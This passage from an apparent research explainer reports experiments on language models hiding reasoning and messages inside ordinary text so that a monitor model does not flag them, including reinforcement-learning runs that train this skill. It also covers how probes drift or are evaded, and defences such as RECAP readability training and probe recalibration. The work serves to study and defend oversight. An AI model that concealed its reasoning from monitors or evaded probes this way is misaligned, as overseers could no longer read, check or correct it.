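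The problems required the models to track something through a series of steps, such as a value that switches between two states or a running sum that starts again at 3. The hardest was a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and the models have to locate it after several moves. The researchers disabled the models' usual private reasoning and asked for an ordinary answer to an unrelated question, with the steps concealed in it.

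Eight leading models first received instructions and examples, without further training. Several could accurately pass on ten given values in text that a monitor model did not flag as suspicious. Essentially none could do the same with values they had to work out themselves. They got the first few right, but their accuracy then fell to chance, which suggests that they had worked out those few internally and were only reporting them. In the shell game, no model answered better with hidden reasoning than with no written reasoning.

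Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, produced a similar gap. With five steps between two states, the model reached near-perfect accuracy in encoded reasoning almost at once and in hidden messaging within about 100 rounds. After 760 rounds, its accuracy in hidden reasoning was only 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance.

Schulz and colleagues then trained six models on correct examples, so the models no longer had to discover the skill themselves. The table shows how many training steps the models needed to reach 95 percent accuracy on the running sum. For runs that never reached 95 percent, it shows the final accuracy, where chance is 33 percent.

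| Model | Hidden messaging | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 (39%) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 (52%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 (36%) |

Inkling is the largest of the six, but its run was also the shortest, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models.

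A packing puzzle, an ordinary task whose answers contain many arbitrary choices, made hidden reasoning much easier. With only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 followed 24 steps in hidden form and gave the right final answer 92 percent of the time, versus 46 percent when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models tested on the puzzle failed. After about 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could follow nine steps perfectly. When the accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, a larger Qwen model succeeded, but the smaller one stayed at chance.

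The researchers changed one of the hidden steps partway through to check whether the models were using them. After the first three or four steps, no successful model recovered the right sequence. Most carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading their own hidden text.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model has to decode the last step, compute the next, conceal it and write sensible text, all in one pass through its layers. Hiding the reasoning in arbitrary choices makes writing sensible text easy, since any choice is sensible. They did not test this explanation. The difficulty may not last, because they used their strongest training methods mostly on models below the frontier, and in the packing puzzle the models that succeeded were the more capable ones.

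This barrier probably gives an interpreter little protection. A verbalizer that passes a fact to its reconstructor only has to send a message, because the subject has already done the reasoning. Its explanations also contain many invented details, which are arbitrary choices of the kind that made the puzzle easy. Similarly, the employment feature only has to carry one bit from earlier layers to later ones. Both channels seem closer to the skill that models learned easily, although this is an inference, because the study tested text and not activations.

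### Training a subject to stay readable

A developer can also use training to make content easier to read. Dingeto calls one such method RECAP, for "readable encodings via co-trained auxiliary predictors". It is the extra training goal that prevented private codes in the experiments with invented stories. The auxiliary predictors, or heads, are small linear decoders attached to one layer of the subject. While the subject learns to predict text, each head tries to read a chosen fact from the subject's activations, and training minimizes the combined loss:

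*L* = *L*(predicting text) + *w* × *L*(heads)

The weight *w* sets how much readability counts in training. The heads' errors also change the subject's weights, so the subject learns to represent the chosen facts in a form that a linear decoder can read. This method rewards the subject when the decoder succeeds, unlike training against a detector, which rewards the subject when the detector fails.

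The drawback is that the subject predicts text slightly worse. Dingeto measured this loss in nats, the natural-logarithm units researchers usually use for it. An increase of 0.01 nats means the subject gives the right next token about 1 percent less probability, on a geometric average.

| Subject | Content kept readable | Added loss (nats) | Fall in probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
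| Small models of invented stories | Chosen facts | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 words | 0.010 | 1% |
| Pythia-160M | 512 words | 0.14–0.20 | 13–18% |

Representing 64 words caused a drop in performance too small to distinguish from zero across three runs. The drop was substantial for 512 words, perhaps because the activation has only 768 dimensions to represent them, but the heads' loss was also weighted ten times as heavily in those runs. Dingeto used a different kind of target and a much lower weight, and kept content readable with a drop close to zero.

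Dingeto checked the result with new probes that had not been used in training. Given one random text that contained a chosen word and another that did not, the probes scored the first higher 97 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 percent for a model trained without heads. The check was necessary because an early version with 512 words had failed without the training loss showing it. Each word was rare, so the heads could achieve a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes could not detect the words. Giving more weight to the rare cases solved the problem.

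The explanations remained unreliable even when the activations were readable. A new verbalizer for Pythia-160M was correct about only 44 to 46 percent of the words it reported in the text, up from 6 percent. A probe could catch many of these errors. Given a true claim and a false one, it scored the true claim higher 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent without RECAP. It did almost as well on false claims chosen to hurt the reconstruction score only slightly. To check one of the chosen words, an inspector should therefore consult the probe before the explanation.

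RECAP's main limit is that developers have to choose in advance which content to keep readable. Probes did no better with RECAP than without it on words that had no head. To keep deception readable, a developer would need many training texts marked as honest or misleading, and would have to suspect before training that deception mattered. The employment feature could still acquire some other second meaning that nobody had thought of.

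RECAP also shows what an activation stores, which may differ from what the model uses. When Dingeto changed the activation at the point where the probes read it, the model's behavior barely changed. A subject could therefore keep a readable copy of a fact and act on a different copy. This matters less if an inspector only wants to know when a text is misleading, since an accurate readable copy is enough.

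As an alternative, Dingeto trained subjects to move their activations closer to what a reconstructor rebuilt from the explanation. This had the opposite effect. The activations became easier to reconstruct because training removed whatever the explanation left out. The subjects predicted text as well as before, but even newly fitted probes could no longer read some of the facts. A developer who checked only the reconstruction score and the quality of the text would have seen no problem.

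### Probes that go out of date

Any probe can lose accuracy when the model it was trained on keeps training, even if nothing rewards the model for evading the probe. In Dingeto's small models, for example, the directions that carried the information had moved. This looks much like cover-source mismatch, because the signal is still there but the detector misreads it.

To recalibrate a probe, an inspector runs the same texts through the old and new versions of the subject and fits a linear map, with an offset, from the new activations to the old ones. The inspector then applies the old probe to the mapped activations. The inspector doesn't need to know which texts are misleading, because the map only has to match each new activation with the old one for the same text. This worked in all nine cases Dingeto tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the directions had also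 stretched or tilted relative to one another. According to Dingeto, other researchers found the same drift and repair in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Recalibration is less certain to work for rare content. A map fitted on ordinary text mainly matches the directions that vary most, so it could misplace a faint direction with little effect on its overall error. Dingeto's probes went out of date through ordinary training, but if training had rewarded the model for evading a probe, the content might have moved into a combination of features that no linear map could make readable again.

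An inspector can check for this with a small reserved set of marked texts. If the old probe fails on them after an update but works again after recalibration, ordinary drift is enough to explain the failure. If recalibration doesn't help but a newly fitted nonlinear probe succeeds, the subject still has the information in a different form. The inspector would then have reason to look more closely at whether anything in the update had rewarded the change.

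RECAP also has to be maintained during further training. When Dingeto removed the heads and continued training, the chosen content became harder to read within a few hundred steps. Keeping the heads on throughout prevented this, with the same increase in loss of about 0.010 nats. Using them intermittently also worked and took about a tenth of the computation. A developer can't add the heads to a model whose weights are already fixed.

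### Changing the interpreter and the inputs

An interpreter kept out of training is most useful if it differs from the one the model was trained against. A second labeler that reads the same excerpts adds little. A probe on another layer, or a verbalizer with an independent reconstructor, would probably miss fewer of the things the first labeler misses. For explanations, the steganographic gap measures how much less a reader outside the training can recover than one involved in it.

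A subject that learned to look normal to an interpreter on its training texts may not look normal on unfamiliar ones. The experiments with hidden passwords give some support for this, since models that had evaded two probes on varied prompts became detectable when the prompts followed a single template.

But new inputs can also mislead the interpreter, much as images from a new camera can mislead a steganography detector. If an earlier copy of the subject exists, the inspector should run the new inputs through it as well.
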